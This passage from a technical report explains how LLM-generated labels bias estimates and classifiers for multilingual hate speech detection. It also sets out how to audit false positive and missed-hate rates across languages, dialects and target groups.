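All these corrections move the estimate towards the human labels, including their mistakes. In the earlier example, the single annotator would estimate a prevalence of 0.73% when the true figure is 0.29%, mostly because of false positives. Perfectly correcting the model to match that annotator's labels would also give 0.73%.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction for errors in the human labels. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert decides the final label for a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the model's. When the annotators' labels carried useful information, the error in simulations and on Wikipedia comments was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone.

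The expert can concentrate on posts that divided the annotators but must also review some on which they agreed. Reviewing only flagged posts, as Tonneau and colleagues did, can't show how much hate the annotators all missed. The method also treats the expert as right by definition, so using one expert per language could still introduce a difference between languages.

### When to label more posts by hand

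When the sample is random and hate is rare, the share of human labelling that PPI++ saves is roughly the model's recall multiplied by its precision. In language A this is 0.90 × 0.34, or about 30%. An annotator with 80% recall and 50% precision would save 40%. One with 90% recall and 9% precision, like the one in the earlier Portuguese example, would save only about 8%, and checking its output could easily take more work than it saves.

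Labelling by hand is therefore better when most of the model's hate labels are wrong or when the model misses most of the hate speech. It is also better when there are fewer than about 200 human labels, because the corrections are unstable with so few.

The human sample also has to be large enough to compare the languages. The true gap between languages A and B is 0.88 percentage points. With 1,000 random posts labelled by hand in each language, PPI++ gives a margin of error of about 0.90 points on that gap, which is too wide to show which language has more hate. With 5,000 in each, the margin is about 0.40 points. Matching that margin with human labels alone would take about 7,300 posts in each language.

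## Training a classifier on the labels

The adjustments above correct an estimated percentage but don't change the individual labels. Wrong labels cause more trouble when researchers use them as training data. Researchers often have an LLM label tens of thousands of posts and then train a much smaller classifier on these synthetic labels, because the classifier can sort millions of posts at little cost. They often start with BERT or a related model, a small language model that already represents general patterns in text, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled posts. The classifier learns to imitate the LLM's labels, including any difference in label rates between languages.

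### How the label rate affects the scores

A classifier that gives probabilities learns which words are more common in hateful posts than in harmless ones, and what share of the training posts are hateful. If a post gives little evidence either way, its score stays close to that share. The scores are therefore wrong for any collection with a different share of hateful posts, a problem called prior shift.

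Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction. For a score *s*, a training share *t* and a new share *n*, it is

corrected score = (*s* × *n*/*t*) / [*s* × *n*/*t* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *n*)/(1 − *t*)]

Qwen labelled 65% of the English web texts in the smaller set as hate or offensive, but only about 2% of those in the pool. If a classifier trained on the smaller set gives an English text from the pool a score of 0.5, the correction multiplies that score by 0.02/0.65, which gives 0.015, and multiplies the remaining 0.5 by 0.98/0.35, which gives 1.4. The corrected score is 0.015/(0.015 + 1.4), or about 1%. A text would need an uncorrected score of 0.989 to have an even chance of being hateful or offensive.

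The same score can correspond to a different probability in German. Only 13% of the German texts in the smaller set had a hate or offensive label. If the classifier has learned each language's rate, a German text with a score of 0.5 has about a 12% chance of being positive in a collection where 2% of texts are positive. A single cutoff of 0.5 would then flag far too many English texts and somewhat too many German ones.

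The formula assumes that hateful and harmless posts in the training data each resemble those elsewhere, and that only their proportions differ. Selecting posts by keyword or model score breaks this assumption, because the harmless posts in such a set are often angrier than usual. The corrected scores are then only approximate.

If the new share is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores. They correct every score using the training share as a first guess, take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average, and a method equivalent to Rogan-Gladen estimated 18.1%. An estimate that is off by nearly five percentage points would be useless when the true share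 of hate speech is 0.3%, so a share estimated from a random gold sample is better for correcting the scores.

### Language as a shortcut

A classifier can easily learn a different rate for each language because almost every word in a post reveals its language. Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, tested this by training multilingual BERT to predict the ratings, from one to five stars, of Amazon reviews in six languages. In the skewed training set, 33.3% of the German, English and Chinese reviews had one star, compared with 6.6% of the French, Spanish and Japanese ones. Five-star reviews had the opposite skew, so each rating was equally common overall.

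In the test set, 20% of the reviews in every language had one star. The classifier predicted one star for 27.3% of the German, English and Chinese reviews and for 13.9% of the others, a gap half as large as the one in its training data. Its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 58.0% after training on a set without the skew. After training on the skewed set, words that didn't describe the product raised or lowered the predicted rating depending on their language.

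The skew is larger in the smaller set of web texts, where the share labelled hateful ranges from 8% in Vietnamese to 65% in English. A program that labelled every English text hateful and every other text neutral would match 82% of Qwen's labels, compared with 75% for one that labelled every text neutral. Training a classifier on these labels therefore strongly rewards treating English itself as a sign of hate.

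### What the 45,940 labels did to BERT

Dang and colleagues added texts with these labels to human-labelled training data from seven datasets in English, German and Vietnamese. They trained three classifiers with and without the added texts: BERT, HateBERT (a version adapted to abusive English posts from Reddit) and their own version adapted to web texts in four languages. The added texts raised macro-F1 in English by 7.0 to 8.5 points but lowered it in German by 1.4 to 3.6 and in Vietnamese by 1.2 to 2.7.

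The English gain comes almost entirely from one test set, the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected. The paper calls its figure for each language an average, but the English figure is much higher than the plain average of the seven test scores, so the researchers seem to have pooled all the predictions before calculating macro-F1. BERT's plain English average, calculated from their table, rises from 67.0 to 70.9. Without the Davidson tweets, it falls slightly, from 69.95 to 69.6, and the other two classifiers' averages also fall slightly.

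The test sets are in order of their share of hateful or offensive texts:

| Test set | Positive share | BERT, human labels | With model labels added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English* | | | | |
| Davidson and colleagues | 83% | 49.4 | 78.4 | +29.0 |
| HateXplain | 59% | 77.7 | 78.9 | +1.2 |
| HateEval | 43% | 58.7 | 60.2 | +1.5 |
| AbusEval | 21% | 52.1 | 51.7 | −0.4 |
| Covid | 20% | 81.1 | 77.4 | −3.7 |
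| Sexism | 13% | 85.9 | 85.2 | −0.7 |
| US election | 13% | 64.2 | 64.4 | +0.2 |
| *German* | | | | |
| Gahd | 43% | 53.2 | 45.7 | −7.5 |
| GermEval 2021 | 37% | 56.4 | 51.5 | −4.9 |
| GermEval 2018 | 34% | 80.5 | 76.3 | −4.2 |
| GermEval 2019 | 34% | 73.4 | 72.0 | −1.4 |
| HASOC | 25% | 68.0 | 69.1 | +1.1 |

The pattern would be expected if the classifier had learned Qwen's label rates. Training on English texts mostly labelled hateful would make it flag more English posts, which helps on test sets with many hateful posts. The added German texts are mostly labelled neutral, so it would flag fewer German posts, and its performance would drop most on test sets with many hateful posts. The German losses do grow with the share of hateful posts in the test set.

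The added labels may also have changed what the classifier counts as positive. The tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset are mostly offensive rather than hateful, and the added English texts include thousands that Qwen labelled offensive. Macro-F1 can't distinguish this explanation from a change in the label rate. Recall and the false positive rate for each test set would help distinguish them, because a classifier that merely flags more posts gains recall but also produces more false positives.

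Adding a small number of labelled Spanish texts barely improved BERT's performance in Spanish. BERT scored 45.2 on Spanish when trained on human-labelled data that contained no Spanish, and 46.7 with the added labels, including those for 1,350 Spanish texts. When the researchers instead trained it on all sixteen human-labelled datasets, including three in Spanish, it scored 76.9.

### Results from the larger pool

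The larger pool helped a small model more. Trained on the human-labelled data alone, Llama3.2-1B had a pooled macro-F1 of 54.8 across the 16 test sets. When Dang and colleagues added the 240,647 pool texts, labelled by the small classifier that combines the four models' probabilities, the score rose by 10.6 points. It improved on 15 of the 16 test sets, so the gain did not come from a single dataset.

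Training on the same labels improved Qwen2.5-14B by only 0.6 points, and its score rose on nine test sets and fell on seven. It was already much better at the task, and it probably had little to learn from the labels because it was one of the four models that labelled the pool.

Training Qwen on the majority-vote labels alone lowered its score by 7.1 points in German compared with training on human labels, but raised it by 6.6 points in Spanish. Fewer than 3% of the pool texts have a hate label, so this training probably made Qwen less likely to flag any text. In the German test sets, at least a quarter of the texts are hateful, so flagging fewer of them means missing a lot of hate. In the Chilean set, where only 6% are hateful, Qwen had been flagging too many texts, and its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 74.1%.

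The German loss remained even though the researchers' cutoff followed the average score, so the vote labels may also contain errors that a different cutoff can't fix. Dang and colleagues suspect that the four models made the same mistakes on German texts.

### Errors that more labels can't remove

Suppose an LLM flags a random 30% of hateful posts and no harmless ones. A classifier trained on unlimited data with these labels would give every hateful post a score of about 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag none of them and a cutoff of 0.2 would flag all of them. If the LLM instead misses every ironic hateful post, the classifier learns to score such posts as harmless, and lowering the cutoff will not recover them.

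LLM labeling errors are at least partly systematic. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares the mistakes of Llama 3 70B with artificial random errors at a similar overall rate. The model's accuracy varied more between classes, and its mistakes depended more on the content of the text.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the limit as a sum:

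classifier's error ≈ *D*(truth, LLM's labels) + average of *D*(LLM's labels, classifier)

Here *D* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. More training data shrinks the second term, because the classifier matches the LLM more closely. The extra data doesn't affect the first term, so performance levels off at a point that depends on the LLM's errors.

A relative of BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets reached a macro-F1 of 75.2 with the human labels, 65.2 with labels from Qwen2.5-3B and 56.5 with labels from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Its scores also varied more with the 7B model's labels, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points across five training runs, compared with 1.0 for the human labels. The same crowd workers labelled both the training and test tweets, which gave the human labels some advantage because the classifier could also learn those workers' habits.

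Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 models on their Bengali comments, where the labelling models had overused the answer "no". On the 500 comments that humans had also labelled, three of the best models had accuracies of 0.89 to 0.93 for hate but macro-F1 scores of only 0.48 to 0.49. A classifier that answered "no" to every comment would have an accuracy of 0.91 and a macro-F1 of 0.48, so the trained models had apparently learned to answer "no" almost every time. However, with macro-F1 scores this low, the highest accuracies are too high for a test set with the reported 46 hateful comments, so the researchers may have used slightly different data.

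The problem had not shown up in the main benchmark, which used LLM labels as the reference. There, BanglaBERT, one of the three classifiers, reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on hate. On the 500 comments it scored 0.48, whether the researchers compared it with human labels or with Claude's. The change of reference therefore can't explain the whole drop. The 500 comments may have been harder, or the training may have been different.

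Hakimi and colleagues had much better results with German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels matched or slightly outperformed those trained on 3,800 labels from crowd workers. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers scored 2.4 to 4.5 macro-F1 points higher than with the 3,800 human labels, and the fourth did worse. GPT-5.2 is far stronger than the Qwen models in Lu and Smith's study, and the crowd workers often disagreed with each other. The study covers only German, so it can't show whether labels of this quality would also avoid a skew between languages.

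Even where more labels help, they may not make up for lower quality. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than those trained on the same number of LLM labels. Using 11,451 LLM labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Labelling those tweets and choosing the model cost less than $0.70, so the gap could be acceptable for a low-stakes task.

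### Training in one language and testing in another

Combining languages can lower performance even when all the labels come from people. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on human-labelled hate speech in 14 languages. They made about half of the training posts hateful in each language, so language gave little clue to the label. They then compared four training sets: the test language alone, all the languages together, all the languages with 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts each, and a group of languages that had transferred well to each other. The macro-F1 scores for seven of the languages were:

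| Test language | That language alone | All together | Equal quotas | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Equal quotas recovered only part of the loss in Persian, Malay and Bengali. One reason for Bengali may be that the quota cut its training data from about 9,000 posts to 2,000. That can't explain the result for Persian, which started with only 2,060 posts and still lost 13 points. Adding the other languages must have caused most of the loss.

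Training on a group of languages matched or improved on single-language training in all 14 languages. The average gain was 2.9 points according to the paper's results table, but 5.6 according to its text. The gains may be somewhat overstated because Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups based on models' scores on the same languages' tests. With two smaller Gemma models, the groups were similar and the average gains were 2.1 and 2.4 points.

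The five groups are French, Spanish, English and German; Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; and Korean and Chinese. A model trained only on Urdu scored 85 in Hindi, as high as one trained on Hindi. A model trained only on English scored 78 in French and 69 in German, and one trained only on Chinese scored 38 in Arabic. Transfer was better between languages with similar grammar and other structural features (a correlation of 0.46) and between datasets from overlapping years (0.35). Neither similarity explains why training on Indonesian posts helped so much in Persian.

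Classifiers trained in one language worked best in another on openly abusive posts. A model trained on Spanish detected crude insults against feminists in Chinese, but missed a post that attacked women by alluding to the family blamed for an emperor's downfall. A model trained on Korean did better on such posts. The researchers suggest that shared culture may help, but they based this on reading examples and did not measure the effect.

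Given these results, it is risky to assume that a classifier trained on English synthetic labels will work in other languages. If a language has no good labels, translating its posts into English and using an English classifier may work better, as *Translate, then Detect* found for most of the languages it studied.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
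| Quotas per language and class | Language as a shortcut | Discarded texts |
| Weights per language and class | Language as a shortcut | Some wrong labels count more |
| Probabilities as training targets | Doubtful labels treated as certain | Models that give no probabilities are unsuitable |
| Human labels mixed in | Systematic errors | Speakers' time in every language |
| A threshold for each language | Scores that mean different things | Gold labels and more human review |

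Taking the same number of positive and neutral texts in every language would discard most of the data. The smaller web set has only 207 positive texts in Spanish, so equal numbers would leave 1,656 of the 45,940 texts. Giving every language the same positive share is enough to stop the classifier from using a text's language as a shortcut to its label. Dropping positive texts to match the Vietnamese share of 7.7% would keep about 37,000 texts, but only 338 of the 7,592 positive English ones.

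**Weights.** Jung and van der Plas keep all the texts and change how much each counts in training:

weight = texts in the language / (number of classes × texts of that class in the language)

In the smaller web set, a positive German text would get a weight of 3.9 and a positive English text 0.8. On the Amazon reviews, this weighting recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the skew. It adds almost no computation, but if many of Qwen's German hate labels are wrong, it makes those errors count about four times as much. It also makes the classifier behave as if half of all texts were positive, so the scores still need the prior-shift correction.

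The classifier can learn from the probability that the LLM gave to "hate", such as 0.47, instead of from the label. Wang and Li recommend storing the full probabilities, but they tested them for statistical estimates, not for training classifiers. If the LLM gives a high probability to the wrong label for an Urdu insult, both the probability and the label will pass that error on to the classifier.

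A model that gives no probabilities can list every plausible label. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) trains a small model to choose among these candidates, and reports better results than training on single labels. The method can't help when the correct label is missing from the list.

The best use of a limited number of human labels depends on finding the LLM's mistakes. Lu and Smith first replaced the labels Qwen2.5-7B was least certain about with human ones. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, this raised macro-F1 from 56.5 to only 61.4. They then had the LLM label each tweet several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever its answers differed. This raised macro-F1 to 74.1, close to the 75.2 from human labels alone, but multiplied the number of LLM runs. The method also misses posts that the LLM gives the same wrong label every time, so some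 of the human labels should go to randomly chosen posts.

Human labels can also be used to train a small classifier that learns how much weight to give each LLM's labels. Dang and colleagues used one to combine the labels from the four models. Training Qwen on the classifier's labels gave a German score of 74.9, compared with 69.9 for majority-vote labels and 77.0 for human labels alone.

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) let a classifier label a text only if exactly one label's probability passed a cutoff, and sent all other texts to people. They chose the cutoff so that the correct label would pass it for 90% of texts. When they used one cutoff for African news in 16 languages, the correct label passed it 90% of the time on average, but only 77.5% of the time for Somali. Separate cutoffs brought every language to between 89% and 91%, and 100 to 200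 labelled texts per language were enough to set them.

The drawback was more human review in the languages that the classifier handled worst. The share of Somali articles sent to people rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. Keeping a threshold that works in English would avoid the extra review, but *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that speakers of languages with less data then get less reliable decisions without any sign that something is wrong.

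Classifying hate speech takes more labels than classifying news topics. Hate is so rare that a classifier could meet the 90% target by labeling every post neutral, so the target has to apply to hateful posts separately. That means finding 100 to 200 hateful examples in each language, drawn from the posts that the classifier will handle. When Vangala and Navya set cutoffs on one official split of a tweet dataset and tested them on another, the figure for Moroccan Arabic fell to 80%.

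A parallel-text test can show whether a remedy has removed the shortcut. A researcher can train one classifier on the original labels and another with quotas or weights, then give both the same posts in English and German. If the first classifier flags many more of the English versions and the second flags similar numbers of each, the remedy has worked. The researcher still has to measure recall in each language, because a classifier that misses nearly all hate in both languages would also pass the test.

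## Auditing who bears the errors

An annotator or classifier that flags similar shares of posts in two languages can still treat their speakers very differently, because its errors do two kinds of harm. If it labels a harmless post as hate, a platform may remove lawful speech, which harms the writer. Missing a hateful post harms the people the post attacks. An audit has to count both kinds of error separately for each group of people.

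Both harms can affect the same community, because someone who quotes an insult to complain about it uses the same words as the person who wrote it.

### One classifier with opposite errors in two languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* evaluates five open systems in eleven languages on two sets of short test posts from the HateCheck collections. The first set has 882 to 973 harmless posts per language that look like hate. They quote or negate hateful statements, mention protected groups, or swear without attacking anyone. The second set has 138 to 145 posts per language containing implicit hate, which attacks a group without slurs or profanity.

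One system, a multilingual toxicity classifier, flagged any post scoring at least 0.5. In French it flagged 41.9% of the harmless posts and missed 54.3% of the implicit hate. In Portuguese the figures were 57.8% and 24.6%. People writing in Portuguese were therefore more likely to have a harmless post flagged, while people targeted by implicit hate in French got less protection.

In both Portuguese and French, the classifier separated hateful posts from harmless ones only slightly better than chance, but its scores were much higher in Portuguese. Its typical score for a harmless post was 0.83 in Portuguese and 0.03 in French, so the same cutoff flagged many harmless posts in Portuguese and missed much of the hate in French. Across the eleven languages, the classifier tended to miss less hate where it flagged more harmless posts (rank correlation −0.73).

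Error rates on these posts, as on others written for tests, are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary posts, but they are useful for comparing the two kinds of error.

### Why the rates can't all be equal

Equal label rates are the wrong target when prevalence differs, even though they may look fair. Suppose an annotator reviews 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 2,000 are hateful in language C but only 500 in language D. If it labels 2,000 posts as hate in each language, at least 1,500 of its hate labels in D are wrong. If it labels 500 in each, it misses at least 1,500 hateful posts in C.

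Equal error rates are a better target, but recall, the false positive rate and precision can't all be equal either. Rearranging the definition of precision gives

false positive rate = recall × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

If recall and precision are the same in both languages, only the prevalence term can differ. It is about four times as large in C as in D, so the false positive rate must be too. The table shows three ways to make two of the rates equal.

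| Equal rates | Language | Hateful posts found | Harmless posts flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate | C | 1,600 | 490 | 80% | 0.50% | 77% |
| | D | 400 | 498 | 80% | 0.50% | 45% |
| Recall and precision | C | 1,600 | 490 | 80% | 0.50% | 77% |
| | D | 400 | 123 | 80% | 0.12% | 77% |
| False positive rate and precision | C | 394 | 490 | 20% | 0.50% | 45% |
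| | D | 400 | 498 | 80% | 0.50% | 45% |

If an annotator finds at least some hate, all three rates can be equal only if hate is equally prevalent in both languages or the annotator never flags a harmless post. Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues published versions of this result in 2016, during a debate about scores that American courts use to predict reoffending.

For users, it is usually most sensible to equalize recall and false positive rates across languages. Harmless posts are then equally likely to be removed in both languages, and hateful posts are equally likely to be detected. The drawback is that more than half of the flags in D are wrong, so D needs more human review for each hateful post found. Equal precision would make reviewers' work more uniform, but in the second pair of rows a harmless post in C is four times as likely to be flagged as one in D.

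The error rate in each language matters as well as the gap between languages, because a platform could close a gap in recall by missing more hate speech in the language it serves best, without detecting any more in the others.

### Guard models in eleven languages

Three of the five systems were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. Two were Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the third was PolyGuard, with 7 billion. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless posts flagged and the second is the share of implicit hate missed.

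| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% / 15.0% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 49.9% / 33.1% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Polish | 43.5% / 42.1% | 31.1% / 18.6% | 63.9% / 2.9% |
| Arabic | 43.4% / 49.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 22.7% / 72.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The larger Qwen model flagged fewer harmless posts and missed less hate than the small one in nine of the eleven languages. In Arabic and Hindi, it flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hate. The researchers also measured how often each model scored a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With the larger model, the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54, so a better model can widen the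 gap between languages.

The Hindi results also show how reporting only one kind of error can mislead. All three guard models missed far more hate in Hindi than in English, although the toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the Hindi hate, so most of it could be recognised. The guard models also flagged the smallest share of harmless posts in Hindi, so a report on wrongful removals alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

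According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, PolyGuard treats Arabic speakers badly both by missing hate and by wrongly flagging harmless posts. The evidence for missed hate is fairly good, but the evidence for wrongful flags is weak because the rates at which PolyGuard flagged harmless posts differed between languages by no more than chance would produce.

The researchers compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same posts. In 51 of 55 system-language pairs, the system was reliably worse at separating hateful posts from harmless ones. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless posts as hateful. The French exceptions probably reflect disputed test posts more than good models.

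The guard models were also built for a different task, checking requests to chatbots, and much stronger general-purpose models now exist. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells a different way to detect harmful messages, so they have an interest in showing that current systems fail. But they used public test posts and released their code and the result for every post.

### The same message in another dialect

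Error rates can differ within a language as much as between languages. The best-studied case is African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be working" means that he works regularly. In 2019, researchers found that text with features of this dialect was more often labeled toxic in widely used hate speech datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Telling human annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in made them less likely to call it offensive.

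LLM labels can pass on the same bias. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to classes such as hate, offensive and abuse more often than tweets in Standard American English. They also had a higher false positive rate for African American English, so a difference in actual abuse can't fully explain the gap.

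Okpala and Cheng also tried mentioning the dialect in the prompt. This made the models harsher and the bias worse, although the same instruction made human annotators more lenient.

Tweets in different dialects usually differ in content too. To remove this difference, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used 20 messages, each written with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labeled whether each message was toxic. Eighteen of them labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 also labeled those versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points.

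First names had much smaller effects. In texts about a person, changing a typically White name to a typically Black one raised the share that models rated aggressive by an average of 1.2 points, and the effect was statistically significant for only one model. An audit that swaps only names could therefore miss most of the bias. However, 20 messages are a small sample, and applying grammatical rules to standard sentences may produce text unlike what speakers of the dialect write.

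Törnberg warns that comparing model labels with a small gold sample is unlikely to reveal such effects. One reason is that the sample may contain too few posts in the dialect. If 2% of 1,000 English posts are in the dialect, a false positive rate of 19% among those 20 posts would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The audit needs a separate sample for the dialect, or matched messages that its speakers have written or checked.

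Gold labels can also hide the error if they come from people outside the community. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), only African Americans fluent in African American English labelled the tweets that used it heavily. Judged against their labels, the emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for general American English. Profanity influenced the labels of outside annotators and models more than those of the community annotators. If outsiders had supplied the gold labels, some of SpanEmo's errors would therefore have counted as correct. The study concerns anger rather than hate, but the same problem can arise in any gold sample.

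### Errors by target group

Annotators' judgements can also depend on which group a post attacks. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) examined about 136,000 labels by some 8,000 crowd workers on posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The data recorded the workers' age, religion, politics and other traits, and the groups the posts attacked. For each label, the researchers then had Solar, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, label the same post while playing a person with the original worker's traits.

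The study examined 1,950 pairings of an annotator trait with a target group, such as Christian annotators and posts about bisexual people. Each pairing was tested for whether annotators with the trait labelled the posts differently from those without it. The labels differed significantly in 900 pairings for the human workers, but in only 65 for the model's personas.

In the 36 pairings where both the model and humans showed differences, the direction and strength of the model's bias were also nearly uncorrelated with those of the human bias (−0.105). Three other models gave similar results. In one of the clearest cases, Solar's Christian personas disagreed with its other personas in 27% of comparisons about bisexual targets. The paper's measure of bias implies that the Christian personas gave the label indicating less hate in about 92% of those disagreements.

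A model that missed half of the hate against migrant workers under every persona would show no differences between personas, so having fewer differences does not make a model fairer than people. Giorgi and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could compare groups of annotators but not measure their errors. Solar was also a weak annotator. Without a persona, it matched only 66% of the human labels. The study provides better evidence against using personas to stand in for missing annotators than it does about the fairness of current models.

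Muslims were 38% of the religious targets in the dataset, but only 56 of the crowd workers, or 0.7%, were Muslim. A majority vote on whether a post is hateful towards Muslims would therefore reflect almost entirely the opinions of non-Muslims. An audit by target group needs enough annotators from each group to show whether their labels differ from the majority's.

An audit also needs two samples for each group. Hateful posts that attack the group show how much hate the annotator misses, and harmless posts that mention it show how often the annotator treats the group's name as a sign of hate. In the eleven-language tests, a keyword list detected some implicit hate only because the posts contained words such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused many of its false positives.

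### Wider protection or cheaper mistakes

These differences matter more as platforms replace human reviewers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already does half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company wants AI to handle more than 90% of reviews of certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

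The argument for using language models as annotators is strongest for languages with few moderators. At a tenth of a cent per label, a platform can check posts that no person would have read. When Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, listed several possible benefits: better moderation in languages with little training data, fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less psychological harm to reviewers.

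The test results partly support this argument. The keyword list missed all the implicit hate in Arabic, while PolyGuard missed only 15.9%. But PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic posts, compared with 4.3% for the list. Whether Arabic speakers would be better off depends on what happens to the flagged posts. If people who know the language review them, the model adds protection but creates more review work. If the platform removes them automatically, it also silences many people who were objecting to hate.

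Critics doubt that the reviewers will be there. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* points to a history of understaffing and slow responses to appeals in markets with little influence over the company, and argues that cutting safety teams will hurt users there most. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta employees also say that some teams have lost a third to a half of their staff and that users now find it harder to reverse a wrongful removal, which makes false positives more harmful.

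CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, is mainly concerned about hate that stays online. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stands for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". This code depends on English pronunciation, so translating the caption could hide its meaning. CyberWell also sees benefits in LLMs, including letting human moderators concentrate on complex cases.

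Much of the dispute depends on what the model replaces. An LLM can improve protection for users in a language that has no moderators, even if it makes many mistakes, but it can reduce protection if it replaces people who speak the language. Either use can save money, so a lower cost per label is not evidence that users are better protected.

Outsiders can rarely use published figures to tell these cases apart. Meta, for example, gave only averages for its newer systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish accuracy indicators for automated moderation in each official EU language. The requirement covers German and Polish but not Arabic, Urdu or Bengali, although many people in Europe post in those languages.

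The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study to guide the industry on these questions. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system and has asked the public how companies should test and audit such systems, including in languages with little training data. It has called for independent oversight and enough data to judge performance. Confidential access may help the Board advise Meta, but users and researchers can't check the result unless the error rates are published.

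### What an audit table should contain

A useful audit gives both error rates for every language, dialect and target group, along with the number of posts behind each rate and a 95% interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for simple random samples because it stays between 0% and 100% and works with small numbers of errors. If the rates are weighted, the intervals have to account for the weights.

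When samples are small, measured error rates can differ widely between languages by chance. Suppose an annotator has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 posts per language, the best and worst measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 posts per language, they will differ by 4.6. An auditor can check for this by repeatedly shuffling the results among the languages and recording the gap each time. If the shuffled gaps are often as large as the observed one, the ranking of languages is weak evidence that their true error rates differ.

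If the typical error rate is 10%, an audit needs about 200 posts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language with a rate of 20%, and about 800 to detect a rate of 15%. These sample sizes apply separately to each kind of error and to each dialect or target group in the comparison. The posts also have to be fairly independent. HateCheck's implicit hate posts come from only about 20 sentence templates per language, so 140 of them carry much less information than 140 independent posts.

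The following table shows invented figures for an audit of one annotator. The auditor collected extra posts for the dialects and target groups instead of relying on the few in the general samples.

| Posts | Harmless posts checked | Wrongly labelled hate (95% interval) | Hateful posts checked | Missed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | | | |
| English | 2,000 | 1.0% (0.6–1.5%) | 200 | 15% (11–21%) |
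| Arabic | 2,000 | 1.2% (0.8–1.8%) | 200 | 35% (29–42%) |
| **Dialect** | | | | |
| African American English | 400 | 4.0% (2.5–6.4%) | 50 | 16% (8–29%) |
| Moroccan Arabic | 400 | 1.0% (0.4–2.5%) | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| **Target group** | | | | |
| Muslims, in English | 400 | 3.0% (1.7–5.2%) | 50 | 10% (4–21%) |
| Migrant workers, in Arabic | 400 | 1.5% (0.7–3.2%) | 50 | 50% (37–63%) |

The annotator wrongly flags similar shares of harmless posts in English and Arabic, but it misses more than twice as much hate in Arabic. The false positive rate is four times as high for African American English, which the English average does not show. Moroccan Arabic has one of the lowest false positive rates and the highest share of missed hate, so it would look well served in a report that covered only wrongful removals.

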